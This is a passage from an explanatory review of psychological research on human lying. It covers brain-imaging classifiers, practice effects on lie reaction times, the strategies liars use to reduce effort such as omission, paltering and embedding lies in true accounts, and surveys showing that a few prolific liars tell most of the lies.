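Most of the imaging evidence comes from lies told on instruction. Of the 45 studies that Meier and colleagues pooled, more than half told participants when to lie, and only about a fifth let them deceive of their own accord. Instructed participants have to remember which cue means what and switch rules from one question to the next, which requires working memory and task switching even if lying itself doesn't. There is meta-analytic evidence that instructed lies engage control regions more than spontaneous ones do, as one would expect if some of the activity came from following instructions.

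Still, instructions can't explain everything. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* describes a poker study in which players showed more prefrontal activity when they deceived spontaneously than when they followed an instruction to lie. Unlike someone told to lie by pressing a key, a poker player also has to work out what an opponent believes and how much to risk. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because changing who decides to lie also changes what else the liar has to do.

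Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem more carefully in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. They scanned 33 people playing two games for real money. In both games, the player saw two ways to divide a sum with another person, for example $10 for the player and $7 for the other, or the reverse. The other person couldn't see the amounts and had to choose an option based only on the player's message.

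In the deception game, the player had to say which option would earn the other person more, so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In the control game, the player could say only "I prefer that you choose option A" or "I prefer that you choose option B", so the selfish message wasn't a lie. The payoffs were the same in both games. Players sent the selfish message 54.6% of the time when it was a lie and 61.9% when it wasn't, so some of their reluctance to send it was specifically about lying.

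Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that assigns a weight to the activity at each point in the brain and adds up the results. For each player, they trained it on the other players' scans, then tested whether it could identify which of that player's two average scans came from lying and which from honesty. It was right for 26 of the 33 players (78.8%). They then tested the same classifier on scans from the control game, in which nobody could lie, and it separated selfish from generous messages for 23 of the 33 (69.7%). A difference of three players is well within chance. The classifier did no better than guessing at distinguishing lies from merely selfish messages. It had mostly learned to recognise selfish choices, or something that goes along with them, such as weighing up the money or feeling uneasy about breaking a social norm.

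To find out whether any sign of deception was left, Lee and colleagues removed what the games had in common. Let b be the classifier's list of weights, and let C be the pattern of brain activity that goes with selfish choices in the control game. The corrected weights are

b − [(C · b) / (C · C)] C

where the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the products. The formula subtracts the part of b that points in the same direction as C. The corrected classifier should then be unable to tell selfish messages from generous ones, and anything it can still detect in the deception game must come from elsewhere.

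The corrected classifier could still detect lies, but only weakly. Given the scans for one lie and one honest message, it ranked the lie higher 56.0% of the time, compared with 56.6% before the correction and 50% for guessing. Given a lie and a merely selfish message, it ranked the lie higher 53.3% of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance. The signal remained in the superior frontal gyrus, which earlier reviews had linked to deception, but disappeared in the left occipital pole, a visual area that had seemed to predict lying well.

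These results don't refute the inhibition account. Players may have had to suppress a fair response in both games, and the correction would then have removed that inhibition along with everything else the games shared. But that inhibition wouldn't be specific to lying. The older studies had no such control game, so it is hard to know how much of the prefrontal activity they found was related to withholding the truth.

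### Are people honest by default?

Someone might decide to lie without deliberating, even if the true answer comes to mind first. Whether people automatically choose honesty or dishonesty is a separate dispute, although both sides also speak of a truth default. *The truth comes naturally! Does it?* (2014) contrasts two theories: Truth-Default Theory, which holds that people naturally tell the truth, and Information Manipulation Theory 2, which holds that lying may come just as naturally, or even more so.

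Much of the evidence comes from dice games like those of Shalvi and colleagues, where participants may have made up their lies in advance. Van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014), in *Limited capacity to lie*, designed a version that makes such planning difficult. They asked 173 people to memorise either two letters or eight and then roll a die three times in private. Participants learned only after the third roll that they would be paid for the first. Those with two letters to remember reported an average of 4.24 for that roll, well above the 3.5 expected from a fair die. Those with eight letters reported an average of 3.60. The groups did not differ reliably on the two unpaid rolls. It seems people cheated when they had attention to spare and were otherwise roughly honest.

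Luck probably exaggerated the difference somewhat, since only 10% of the people with eight letters reported a six, fewer than the 17% expected if everyone were honest. It is also unclear which part of cheating was disrupted by remembering the letters. People find it easier to claim a six if they have just rolled one that didn't count, because the lie then feels less like an invention. Van ’t Veer and colleagues suggest that even this self-justification takes some mental capacity. If so, remembering the letters may have kept people from finding an excuse without making the lie itself any harder.

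Later meta-analyses haven't settled whether honesty or dishonesty is the automatic response. Köbis and colleagues found that pushing people to rely on intuition made them more dishonest when the victim was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, but made no clear difference when a particular person stood to lose. So the automatic response may depend on who would be hurt.

The answer may also depend on who is tempted. In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions* (2009), people could gain money by falsely claiming to have predicted coin flips. Those who behaved honestly showed no extra activity in control regions when they passed up the chance to cheat, so they didn't seem to be resisting temptation. Those who claimed suspiciously many correct predictions showed extra activity in these regions both when they cheated and when they refrained. More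 recent work by Speer and colleagues suggests that control makes habitual cheaters more honest but helps generally honest people to cheat. On this view, control lets people depart from their usual behavior, and honesty is the default only for people who are usually honest.

The evidence best supports a truth default that concerns answers rather than moral choices. When someone knows the answer to a question, it normally starts to come to mind before a lie does, and the liar often uses it to produce the lie. Liars probably also have to suppress the truth at times, especially when they must answer quickly, but no experiment has cleanly separated suppression from the other steps in lying. The truth's head start can also change. In *The ease of lying* (2011), people found lying harder when the task had them tell the truth most of the time, and easier when it had them lie often.

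## Does practice make lying as easy as telling the truth?

Practice can make a particular lie almost as quick to tell as the truth. It is much less clear whether practice makes people quicker at lying in general. The first researchers to study the effect of practice thought it did not narrow the gap between lying and telling the truth at all.

### The early experiments

In 2005, Johnson, Barnhardt and Zhu had people memorise a list of words, then judge whether each word they saw was old or new, answering honestly in some blocks of trials and lying in others. Practice did not reduce the extra difficulty of lying, as measured by behaviour and brain activity, and the researchers doubted that even "thousands of trials of practice" would remove it entirely. In the same year, Vendemia, Buzan and Green had people lie and tell the truth about themselves over three sessions. The gap in reaction times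 between lies and truths didn't shrink, but the gap in errors did. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) also reported that lies stayed slower than truths, regardless of how prepared people were to deceive.

Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) point out in *Learning to Lie* that the two practice experiments were flawed because participants practised telling the truth as well as lying. Johnson and colleagues mixed honest and deceptive blocks in random order, so an honest block could undo what participants had learned in the last deceptive block. Vendemia and colleagues had people tell the truth on exactly half the trials. If practice speeds up honest and deceptive answers equally, the gap between them stays the same however good people become at lying.

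### Training people to lie

*The ease of lying* found that people lied more easily the more often they had to lie, a pattern researchers call the truth proportion effect. But the experiment measured lying only while people were telling unequal numbers of lies and truths. Van Bockstaele and colleagues wanted to know whether the effect would last.

Forty-five students in Ghent took a Sheffield lie test with 72 questions about their day, such as "Did you drink water?", and 42 were included in the analysis. Half were balanced questions, on which students lied half the time throughout the experiment. The other half were training questions. During the 540 trials of the training phase, one group always lied in answer to the training questions, one always told the truth, and a third lied half the time. Across both sets of questions, the three groups therefore lied on 75%, 25% and 50% of trials in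 this phase. Before and after training, all groups lied half the time on both sets.

| Lie effect (ms) | Mostly lies | Half and half | Mostly truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced questions, before training | 222 | 148 | 163 |
| Balanced questions, during training | 53 | 145 | 239 |
| Balanced questions, after training | 180 | 171 | 127 |
| Training questions, before training | 111 | 226 | 189 |
| Training questions, after training | 24 | 131 | 269 |

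During training, the group that lied most had the smallest lie effect on the balanced questions. This difference between groups disappeared as soon as the proportions returned to normal. On the training questions, the difference remained, and the frequent liars were then almost as quick to lie as to tell the truth. Errors followed the same pattern. So practice seems to make the rehearsed lies easy, but not lying in general.

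The lasting effect is less certain than the last row of the table suggests. The frequent liars already had the smallest lie effect on the training questions before any practice, and the change in the differences between groups was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.11), though the corresponding change in errors was reliable. The lie effect fell by 87 milliseconds in the frequent liars and by 95 in the half-and-half group, which had no special practice at lying, but rose by 80 in the students who had practised the truth. With only 14 students in each group, it's hard to say whether practising a lie made it easier or practising the truth made lying harder.

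Each training question came up six times, and a student in the mostly-lies group gave the same false answer every time, so the students may simply have memorised their answers. Someone who hadn't greeted a police officer that day could learn that the answer to that question was "yes", as one learns an answer for a quiz. Walczyk's theory predicts this, since it holds that a practised liar recalls the lie instead of constructing it. Memorisation would also explain why the benefit didn't spread, because remembering one answer doesn't help with a different question.

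### Why frequent lying helps for a while

The temporary change on the balanced questions needs another explanation, and Van Bockstaele and colleagues offer three. The first is that switching between lying and telling the truth takes time. When most answers are lies, a lie usually follows another lie, but a truth usually follows a lie and so requires a switch. The delay then falls mainly on truths, which narrows the gap. Another possibility is that people respond slowly to whatever is rare, and in this group truths were rare. The last is goal neglect, which means failing to keep part of the task in mind. People who have been lying for several minutes keep the goal of lying active but neglect the goal of telling the truth, so they are slow or make mistakes when they occasionally have to answer truthfully.

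Suchotzki and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which lie effects were larger when the questions came more slowly. That fits with goal neglect, since people's attention has more time to wander between questions.

In *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) tried to separate these explanations. In their first experiment, 121 students answered questions in runs of ten. The runs used to compare the groups alternated strictly between lies and truths, so every group switched equally often in them. In the runs between these, one group only lied, another only told the truth and the third did a mixture of both.

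With switching held constant, the truth proportion effect remained in the error rates. Students made 1.5 percentage points more errors on lies than on truths in the mostly-lies group, 3.9 in the half-and-half group and 7.2 in the mostly-truths group. The effect disappeared from the reaction times, where lies took 88, 95 and 57 milliseconds longer than truths in the same three groups, differences that did not reliably vary between groups. Switching may therefore account for much of the effect on speed but not for the effect on accuracy. Alternatively, the mostly-truths group may have been hurrying, since it was the fastest overall. People in a hurry might blurt out the truth on a difficult lie trial instead of answering slowly, so the extra difficulty would show up as errors.

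In the second experiment, 68 students answered general-knowledge questions. Before half of the questions, the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" appeared for a second to remind them what to do next. Before the others, they saw only a cross.

| Average time (ms) | Mostly lies | Half and half | Mostly truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, no reminder | 1,607 | 1,705 | 1,578 |
| Truths, no reminder | 1,590 | 1,508 | 1,267 |
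| Lie effect, no reminder | 16 | 197 | 311 |
| Lies, with reminder | 1,598 | 1,587 | 1,399 |
| Truths, with reminder | 1,432 | 1,426 | 1,272 |
| Lie effect, with reminder | 166 | 161 | 126 |

(Some lie effects differ by a millisecond from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Without a reminder, the frequent liars took almost no longer to lie than to tell the truth. They lied about 100 milliseconds faster than the half-and-half group, but they also told the truth about 80 milliseconds slower, so getting better at lying was only part of the reason. When they saw a reminder, they told the truth faster and a normal lie effect returned. In the mostly-truths group, the reminder sped up the lies, by 179 milliseconds. If frequent lying had made lying the easiest response, a one-word reminder on a screen shouldn't have been enough to reverse that.

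Goal neglect predicts these results, although a one-second warning also gives people time to prepare for a switch. The reminders' effect on errors was weaker and could have been due to chance.

If the truth proportion effect holds outside the laboratory, an occasional liar is at a disadvantage, because someone who is honest nearly all day is much like a participant in the mostly-truths condition. Van Bockstaele and colleagues suggest that interrogators could exploit this by surrounding the crucial question with many others whose answers they can check. They acknowledge that the effect may not hold when a suspect has to give longer answers or has a lot to lose.

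### The comparison across studies

The meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues fits less well with the idea that practice makes lying easier. Tasks with more trials gave people more practice but did not have smaller lie effects. The estimated effect of extra trials is fairly precise. Even at the end of its margin of error most favourable to practice, another 500 trials would lower Cohen's d by only 0.2.

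However, only two of the studies had more lies than truths, so nearly all participants practised telling the truth at least as much as lying. The early experiments had the same weakness. Longer tasks also average out more of the random variation in people's answers, which tends to raise d and could hide a small benefit from practice.

Studies with mostly truthful trials also had a smaller average lie effect than studies with equal numbers of lies and truths (d = 1.18 against 1.44), the opposite of what the truth proportion effect would lead us to expect. Suchotzki and colleagues noticed that experimenters in the studies with mostly truthful trials more often urged participants to lie convincingly, which was associated with smaller effects. The proportion of truths was even more closely tied to the type of task. For instance, a Concealed Information Test normally has more truths than lies,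 while a Sheffield test usually has equal numbers. Experiments that change only the proportion are better evidence than a comparison between such different tasks, so this result is not a strong reason to doubt the truth proportion effect.

### Practising on purpose

Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, suspected that practice had failed in earlier experiments partly because nobody had asked participants to improve. They recruited 48 people in China and showed them names, birth dates and home towns. In the honest block, participants pressed one key for their own details and another for someone else's. In the deceptive block they did the reverse, in effect claiming to be the other person. Everyone completed both blocks twice.

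One group spent the time in between judging whether dots were moving, and its lie effect did not change. A second group saw its own results, learned that slow or mistaken answers could give a liar away, and was told to do better. That alone reduced the average lie effect from 112 to 63 milliseconds. A third group received the same instructions and also practised lying for 360 trials. Its lie effect fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds and was no longer reliably different from zero.

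These participants don't seem to have closed the gap by slowing down when they told the truth. Their truths took 505 milliseconds after training, slightly less than the average of 521 for truths in the whole experiment. But about half of the improvement may have come from the instructions rather than practice, since people who only received the instructions improved about half as much.

Like the students in Van Bockstaele and colleagues' study, these participants practised specific lies. The task used only six items, and each came up 45 times during training. Someone travelling on a false passport might rehearse a name, birth date and home town in much the same way, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would make it easier to lie about what they did yesterday. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

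If lying involves overriding a natural response, practice at overriding a different one might make lying easier. Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*. Between two rounds of a lie test, one group practised pressing the left key when something appeared on the right of the screen, and vice versa. Their lie effect fell from 584 to 392 milliseconds.

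It also fell in the three comparison groups, by 67 milliseconds in people who practised pressing the key on the same side, 139 in people who did a task unrelated to position, and 121 in people who did no task. None of the three drops was statistically reliable on its own, but they are large enough to suggest that much of the first group's improvement came from taking the lie test a second time. The study is therefore weak evidence that people can become better liars by practising something else.

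### Rehearsing a story

People who expect questions about something serious can prepare more than a "yes" or "no". *Eye Movements and Other Cognitive Cues to Rehearsed and Unrehearsed Deception* (Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues, 2013) studied this with a staged theft. In the study, 138 students played applicants for a research job. When the interviewer left the room, they followed instructions to search her desk and steal five dollars. In the interrogation that followed, some told the truth about the theft, some lied without preparation, and some lied after having three minutes to prepare with a list of the nine relevant questions.

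Three minutes of rehearsal made no reliable difference to how quickly students answered yes/no questions, which leave little to prepare. On questions that allowed more than two answers, honest students took 638 milliseconds to begin, rehearsed liars 767 and unrehearsed liars 881. Because some people are generally faster than others, the researchers also subtracted each student's usual time on neutral questions. After this adjustment, unrehearsed liars were 279 milliseconds slower than honest students, while rehearsed liars were only 84 milliseconds slower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

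Rehearsed liars still differed from honest students in other ways. They used an average of 3.6 words to answer these questions, compared with 1.5 for honest students, and they contradicted themselves at least as often as unrehearsed liars. Walczyk and colleagues suggest that the rehearsed liars had prepared answers about the theft without working out how these would fit with the rest of what they said about the interview.

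Other research also suggests that practice has a limited benefit. In *LIE Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load* (Walczyk, Griffith and colleagues, 2012), 145 adults watched videos of real crimes and then acted as witnesses. Those who told the truth responded fastest and contradicted themselves least, even though some of the liars had rehearsed. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* describes three meta-analyses of preparation, with mixed results and weak effects overall. The meta-analyses did find that people start speaking sooner and pause silently less often when they have planned what to say.

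Walczyk and colleagues cite two studies from the 1980s to support their view that a well-rehearsed lie can take less effort than the truth. They also warn that a little rehearsal may not help, or may even make lying harder, because the liar has to search memory for an unfamiliar answer while the truth comes to mind automatically. In the laboratory tasks, Van Bockstaele and colleagues found that frequent or practised lies could become as easy as truths, but found no evidence that they became easier than truths.

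Rehearsal probably changes the kind of mental work that lying takes, as well as the amount. Morgan et al. (2009) compared rehearsed lies about an experience with spontaneous ones, and found that different sets of cognitive test scores predicted how much each type of lie slowed people down. Hu and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study in which memorised lies produced less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex than spontaneous ones, which suggests less conflict between the lie and the truth. People who repeat a story until they believe it are no longer lying.

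A liar can rehearse only for questions they expect. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an experiment in which interviewers asked unexpected questions, for example by having people draw the layout of a place. Liars found these questions harder than honest people did, and 80% of participants could be classified correctly from their answers. In the reaction-time experiments, too, practice on one set of questions did not help with another.

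### Getting used to dishonesty

Repeated lying may also change how lying feels, separately from how much attention it needs. In *The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016), people advised a partner about how much money was in a jar of pennies, and could sometimes earn more by misleading the partner. Their dishonesty grew over the experiment when it was in their own interest. Brain scans of some participants showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to dishonesty as it was repeated. The more this response shrank from one decision to the next, the more the person's dishonesty increased on the decision after that.

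Garrett and colleagues suggest that lying is unpleasant at first, which keeps people's lies small, and that this discomfort wears off. In Walczyk's theory, losing this discomfort would affect the decision to lie. The man who denied an affair rated getting away with it at only 3 because he expected to feel guilty. If years of deception raised that rating to 4, the expected value of denial would rise from 1.4 to 2.2, but the lie would be no easier to construct.

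However, the amygdala also responds to things that are new or important, and many of its responses weaken with repetition, so a smaller response doesn't prove that people felt less guilty. They may also have exaggerated more because nothing bad had happened after their earlier exaggerations.

Habituation could still make people lie faster if stress causes part of the usual delay, because lying would bother them less. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that people name the colour of a word more slowly when the word is emotional, so the stress of lying may slow liars down in a similar way. To test this, researchers would have to time people's lies as well as measure how dishonest they become.

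## How do liars keep the effort low?

In most reaction-time experiments, participants can't choose an easy lie. Twan has to deny his own name immediately by pressing a key. The husband whose wife asks where he was last night can instead leave out who he was with, or describe an evening last week when he really did work late. Either would spare him some of the six steps that are supposed to make lying harder than telling the truth.

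### When a lie is easier than the truth

McCornack, Morrison and colleagues (2014) argue in *Information Manipulation Theory 2* that deception is a form of problem-solving. When an honest answer would cause trouble, the speaker looks for a quick alternative that is good enough. Srour explains in *The General Theory of Deception* that, in McCornack and colleagues' theory, truths and lies come from the same speech-production system. The speaker uses whatever is easiest to retrieve from memory and adjusts the answer while talking. In Walczyk and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a person decides to lie and then constructs the lie.

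On this view, the effort of lying varies. According to Van Bockstaele and colleagues, the theory predicts that lying will be harder when the truth comes easily to mind, or when the liar has to search long-term memory for material. Lying may be easier when these conditions are reversed. Suppose a woman turns down a dinner invitation because of an old quarrel between her brother and another guest. Explaining this honestly would take several minutes and some tact, while "I've got a cold" takes a second, and she has used it before. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* gives the example of a doctor who finds it harder to tell a patient that he is dying than to say there is hope.

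These examples slightly exaggerate how much easier lying is, because they compare a short lie with a long or painful truth. The woman could also say "I can't make it", which is true and just as short. The theory is more convincing when the listener expects a reason and the real one is complicated.

*A Commentary on Information Manipulation Theory 2* credits the theory with debunking the "myth" that deception inherently takes more effort than honesty. The evidence doesn't show that this is a myth, since no study in Suchotzki and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people were reliably slower to tell the truth than to lie. McCornack and colleagues could fairly reply that these studies mostly asked about things people knew well, which is when their theory also predicts that lying will be harder. But then the studies don't test the more interesting half of the theory, which is about when lying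 isn't harder.

*Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison and colleagues, 2026) was the first formal test of the theory. In deceptive messages collected at two institutions, false information was more common than vagueness, which was more common than irrelevance. The more problematic a piece of information was in the situation, the more likely people were to falsify it. Both results matched the predictions, but they concern what people say, and the theory's claims about effort need a different kind of test.

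Walczyk and colleagues, citing a personal communication from McCornack, say that the theory explains the spontaneous lies of ordinary conversation but applies less well when the stakes are high. Sporer (2016), in *Deception and Cognitive Load*, regards the two theories as complementary for this reason. But he agrees with McCornack and colleagues that the easiest way to tell most lies is to stay as close to the truth as possible.

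### Leaving things out

The simplest way to keep the effort low is to leave out the awkward part. If the husband tells his wife about the restaurant and the food but not his companion, he has nothing to invent and no false story to remember. He has still deceived her, though strictly speaking he hasn't lied.

In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) asked 194 people online, most of them American, to describe in their own words how they lie. The most common strategy was leaving out information, which 76 people (39%) described. In *Sorting Insiders From Co-Workers*, some participants in a simulated workplace played insiders secretly working against their organisation. When questioned, they used fewer words than their colleagues, and the researchers suggest this may be because they were leaving things out.

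Omission still requires the liar to hold back the truth, and Sporer thinks this can be hard work. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, in which a person trying not to think of something relies on two mental processes. One is a deliberate search for other things to think about, which takes effort. The other is an automatic check for the unwanted thought, which takes little effort but keeps that thought ready to surface. When people are busy or under pressure, the deliberate search suffers more, so the unwanted thought comes to mind more often. Wegner found a similar effect with movement when people tried to hold a pendulum steady while counting backwards from 1,000 in threes. If the same applies to deception, the husband is most likely to mention his companion when he is distracted. But Sporer acknowledges that some of the experiments were very simple, and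 he would like to see the theory tested on more complex material.

### Misleading with the truth

A person can also deceive someone by saying something true. If the husband says "You know how busy the office has been", his wife may conclude that he was there. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this paltering and distinguishes it from omission, in which the deceiver fails to mention something.

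François Mitterrand, the president of France, used a similar tactic in 1993, when a journalist asked him about accusations, later proved true, that he had ordered illegal wiretaps during his first term. Srour quotes his reply that the presidential palace was not wiretapping anything and that he didn't know how to tap a phone. The second statement may well have been true, but he was accused of ordering the wiretaps, not installing them. The first could also have been literally true by then, since the accusations concerned earlier years.

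Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, removes the need to invent a falsehood and makes it easier to stay consistent, because true statements can't contradict the facts. The deceiver still has to work out which truth will mislead the listener, which may be harder than telling a simple lie. Rogers and colleagues found that paltering is common in negotiations and that many negotiators prefer it to lying outright. But they mainly studied its ethics and its effect on reputations, so their results don't show that people choose it to save effort.

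### Mixing lies with truth

Liars often have to say something false, but they can make it a small part of a true account. Researchers call this an embedded lie. *Cues to deception* mentions a convicted murderer who told the truth about one part of his day and lied about another. A liar who does this has to invent and remember only the false part, and can recall the rest as an honest person would.

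People include some truth in their lies even when an experimenter tells them to lie. In *All mouth and trousers*, 55 people lied about their opinions in an interview and then estimated how much of what they had said was true. Their average estimate was about 30%, compared with 97% for another 55 people who told the truth.

Verigin and colleagues also asked people to rate their ability to get away with lies from 1 to 10 and to choose the methods they use from a list. They classed people who rated themselves 8 or more as good liars and those who rated themselves 3 or less as poor ones.

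| Method chosen from the list | Poor liars (51) | In between (75) | Good liars (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding the lie in a true story | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Keeping the statement clear and simple | 39% | 65% | 63% |
| Telling a plausible story | 33% | 48% | 63% |
| Giving details nobody can check | 24% | 39% | 51% |
| Using previous experience or memory | 20% | 31% | 32% |
| Being vague or avoiding details | 55% | 47% | 31% |
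| Inventing everything | 4% | 8% | 9% |

Very few people in any group said they invented everything. Self-described good and poor liars differed most in their use of embedding. Poor liars more often said they were vague, which is probably the easiest method on the list. So people who think they lie well don't simply choose the easiest method, and they may be willing to do a bit more work to avoid sounding evasive.

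This is weak evidence about skill, because nobody tested whether the good liars could actually deceive people. Verigin and colleagues suggest that some may have overrated their ability because they told only trivial lies. The groups also hardly differed when they described their methods in their own words. Only 28% of the good liars mentioned using truthful information, compared with 14% of the poor liars, and that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard to describe what they do without a prompt, but the good liars may also have ticked whichever strategies sounded clever.

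Verigin and colleagues cite a study in which criminal offenders' main strategies also included staying close to the truth and not giving away information. They cite Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2007), *Guilty and innocent suspects' strategies during police interrogations*, for the finding that guilty and innocent suspects both try to control the impression they make, but liars do so more.

### Borrowing from a real memory

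A liar who needs a whole false episode can reuse a real one. Walczyk and colleagues' plausibility principle predicts that liars will do this before they invent anything. If the husband says last Tuesday's late evening at the office was last night, his story is also easier to remember, because most of it happened.

Leins, Fisher and Ross (2013), in *Exploring Liars' Strategies for Creating Deceptive Reports*, tested whether people draw on previous experiences when they can choose the content of their lies. In the first study, which had 35 participants, 67% of liars did so, and in the second, 86% did. Most of the details were typical or routine things that the liars had experienced relatively often and recently, as one would expect if people use whatever comes to mind most easily.

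Some liars borrow from real memories even when told to invent. Sporer describes a study, conducted with Walther, in which people talked about taking their driving test. Some had taken it, while others hadn't yet and were told to invent the story freely. A large proportion of the inventors later admitted that they had used memories of their own driving lessons.

But borrowing doesn't necessarily make lying as easy as telling the truth. The same people had time to prepare and spent about two minutes on it on average. Yet when an interviewer asked four open questions about the test, the liars took substantially longer to begin answering three of them. They had no true version to suppress, because they hadn't taken their own test yet. Sporer's explanation is that people who have experienced an event can retrieve its details faster than others can assemble them. The sample was small.

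### Short answers, uncheckable details and preparation

Keeping a story short leaves a liar less to invent and remember. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that keeping the story simple is a popular strategy among liars. Every extra detail is a possible lead for an investigator, and liars may expect to have to repeat the story in a later interview.

Liars can often give short answers in conversation. In *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, a husband who skipped work to go gambling can answer "How was your day?" with "fine", which is what an honest husband might say. Liars in an interview can also borrow words from the question, or gain time by asking the interviewer to repeat it. Brevity seems to matter more in speech than in writing. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* notes that spoken lies tend to be shorter than spoken truths, while some studies of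 written statements found that people use more words when they lie. Writers have time to plan and edit, so extra words are less of a burden.

A very short account can sound uncooperative, so some liars add details that nobody can check. The husband might say that he sat at his desk thinking about a difficult client. He still has to invent the detail, but he has less need to make it fit what his wife could find out. Opinions are useful for the same reason. If an investigator asks a thief "Who do you think may have stolen the money?", the investigator can't easily prove the answer false. An innocent person may think about the question more carefully than the thief does.

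Liars can also prepare answers to questions they expect, which lets them do some of the work when nobody is watching, but not everyone does this. Of the 55 people who lied about their opinions in *All mouth and trousers*, 25 (45.5%) said they had used a strategy to appear convincing, compared with 13 (23.6%) of the truth-tellers. The most common strategy among the liars was to improvise.

### Believing the lie

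All these methods leave the liar knowing the truth. Someone who came to believe the false version would have nothing to hold back and no second version to keep track of. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), von Hippel and Trivers argue that people evolved the ability to deceive themselves because it helped them deceive others. Self-deceivers avoid the mental load of conscious lying and the signs that may give it away. Others may also punish them less if the falsehood comes out, because it looks like an honest mistake.

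Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived because different parts of the mind can hold different information. A person's conscious memories or attitudes may therefore conflict with unconscious ones. People can also avoid learning an unwelcome truth, for instance by stopping their search for evidence once they find something they like.

The journal published the paper with commentaries from other researchers. Steven Pinker objected that self-deception requires the mind to hold an accurate version of the facts as well as an inaccurate one, so someone who overestimates their own talent may simply be wrong. Robert Kurzban went further and argued that if the mind consists of many parts with different information, there is no single self to be deceived.

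These objections also affect the claim about effort. If the husband's mind still stores the truth, something has to keep it out of his awareness, and that may take effort. If his mind no longer stores it, he can answer as easily as an honest man, but he has lost the information he needs to avoid the friend's name or stay away from the restaurant's waiter. Debey and colleagues' experiments suggest that liars make use of the truth.

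*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested part of the theory. After participants had done a difficult mental task, some learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This group became more overconfident about their performance, even in private. The researchers also used unreliable feedback to raise some participants' confidence, which made them more persuasive face to face.

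This is good evidence that people's beliefs can shift in a useful direction when they have someone to persuade. But the participants didn't know exactly how well they had done, which left room for wishful thinking, whereas the husband knows where he was. The experiments also measured belief and persuasion, not mental effort, so they only indirectly support the reduction in effort that von Hippel and Trivers describe.

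### What lying does to the liar's memory

Telling a lie usually seems to make people believe it less, so liars probably can't reach this state just by repeating themselves. In *Fabrication deflation?* (Polage, 2004), people made up convincing accounts of childhood events that they thought had probably not happened to them. Most became less confident afterwards that the events had occurred, perhaps because they remembered inventing the accounts. A minority became more confident. Polage's later work linked this to poor source monitoring, which is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from experience, imagination or something one has heard.

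The effect also depends on the kind of lie. Vieira and Lane (2013), in *How you lie affects what you remember*, found that people remembered invented descriptions better than false denials. Otgaar and Baker (2018) propose in *When lying changes memory for the truth* that this is because inventing a description takes mental effort, while denying something takes little. Inventing a description leaves a memory that the person may later mistake for a real one, whereas people who deny something may later forget having discussed it at all.

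If that is right, the easiest lies are also the easiest to forget. This may not matter much for a denial, since a liar who forgets it can usually guess that he denied whatever was embarrassing. He can't guess an invented detail that way, which is another reason to borrow details from real life.

### The costs that remain

The liar still has to judge what the listener knows and believes. Someone who palters, or misleads with true statements, relies on this judgment more than most liars do, and even someone with a well-prepared story has to watch for signs that it isn't working. Someone who embeds lies in a truthful account also still has to switch between truth and lies, which takes effort.

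Follow-up questions can also make lying harder again. The gambling husband can answer "How was your day?" with "fine", but "Why couldn't I reach you today when I called your cell four times?" requires an explanation. He can no longer avoid the subject, and any story he tells has to fit the times of the four missed calls.

The greatest danger for many liars is that someone will check their story. A husband who borrows a memory from another day may get every detail right except the date, but a colleague who remembers him leaving at five can still expose him. Staying vague reduces this risk but can arouse suspicion. Verigin and colleagues describe an interviewing method, the Verifiability Approach, that exploits liars' preference for details that nobody can check. An honest husband can name the colleague who was at the next desk, while a liar has to stay vague, risk naming someone who wasn't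 there, or persuade a colleague to lie for him.

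## Do some people lie more easily than others?

A small minority of people lie far more often than everyone else, and some people look much more honest than others. It is harder to say who finds lying least effortful. A "good liar" could mean someone who lies constantly, lies with little effort or is usually believed, and a person can have one of these traits without the others. For example, someone who lies once a year, after agonising over every word, might always get away with it.

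### How often people lie

In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many times they had lied in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, similar to earlier diary studies, but most people (59.9%) reported no lies, while 5.3% accounted for half of all reported lies.

Luck can't explain this lopsided result. If everyone were equally inclined to lie, the counts would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, fairly rare events occur in a fixed period. With a daily average of 1.65 lies, about 19% of people would tell none on a given day and 0.7% would tell six or more, compared with 7.9% in the survey.

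Surveys elsewhere also found that a few people tell a large share of the lies. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, 11.1% of participants told 59.3% of the lies, although the highest answer, 150 lies in a day, made up about a sixth of the total. Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, reanalysed a British survey of 2,980 adults to find a cutoff between ordinary and prolific liars. They removed the people who reported the most lies until the variance of the remaining counts roughly equalled the mean, as it does in a Poisson distribution. This put the cutoff at five lies a day. The 9.7% of people at or above it averaged 9.18 lies a day, compared with 1.31 for the rest.

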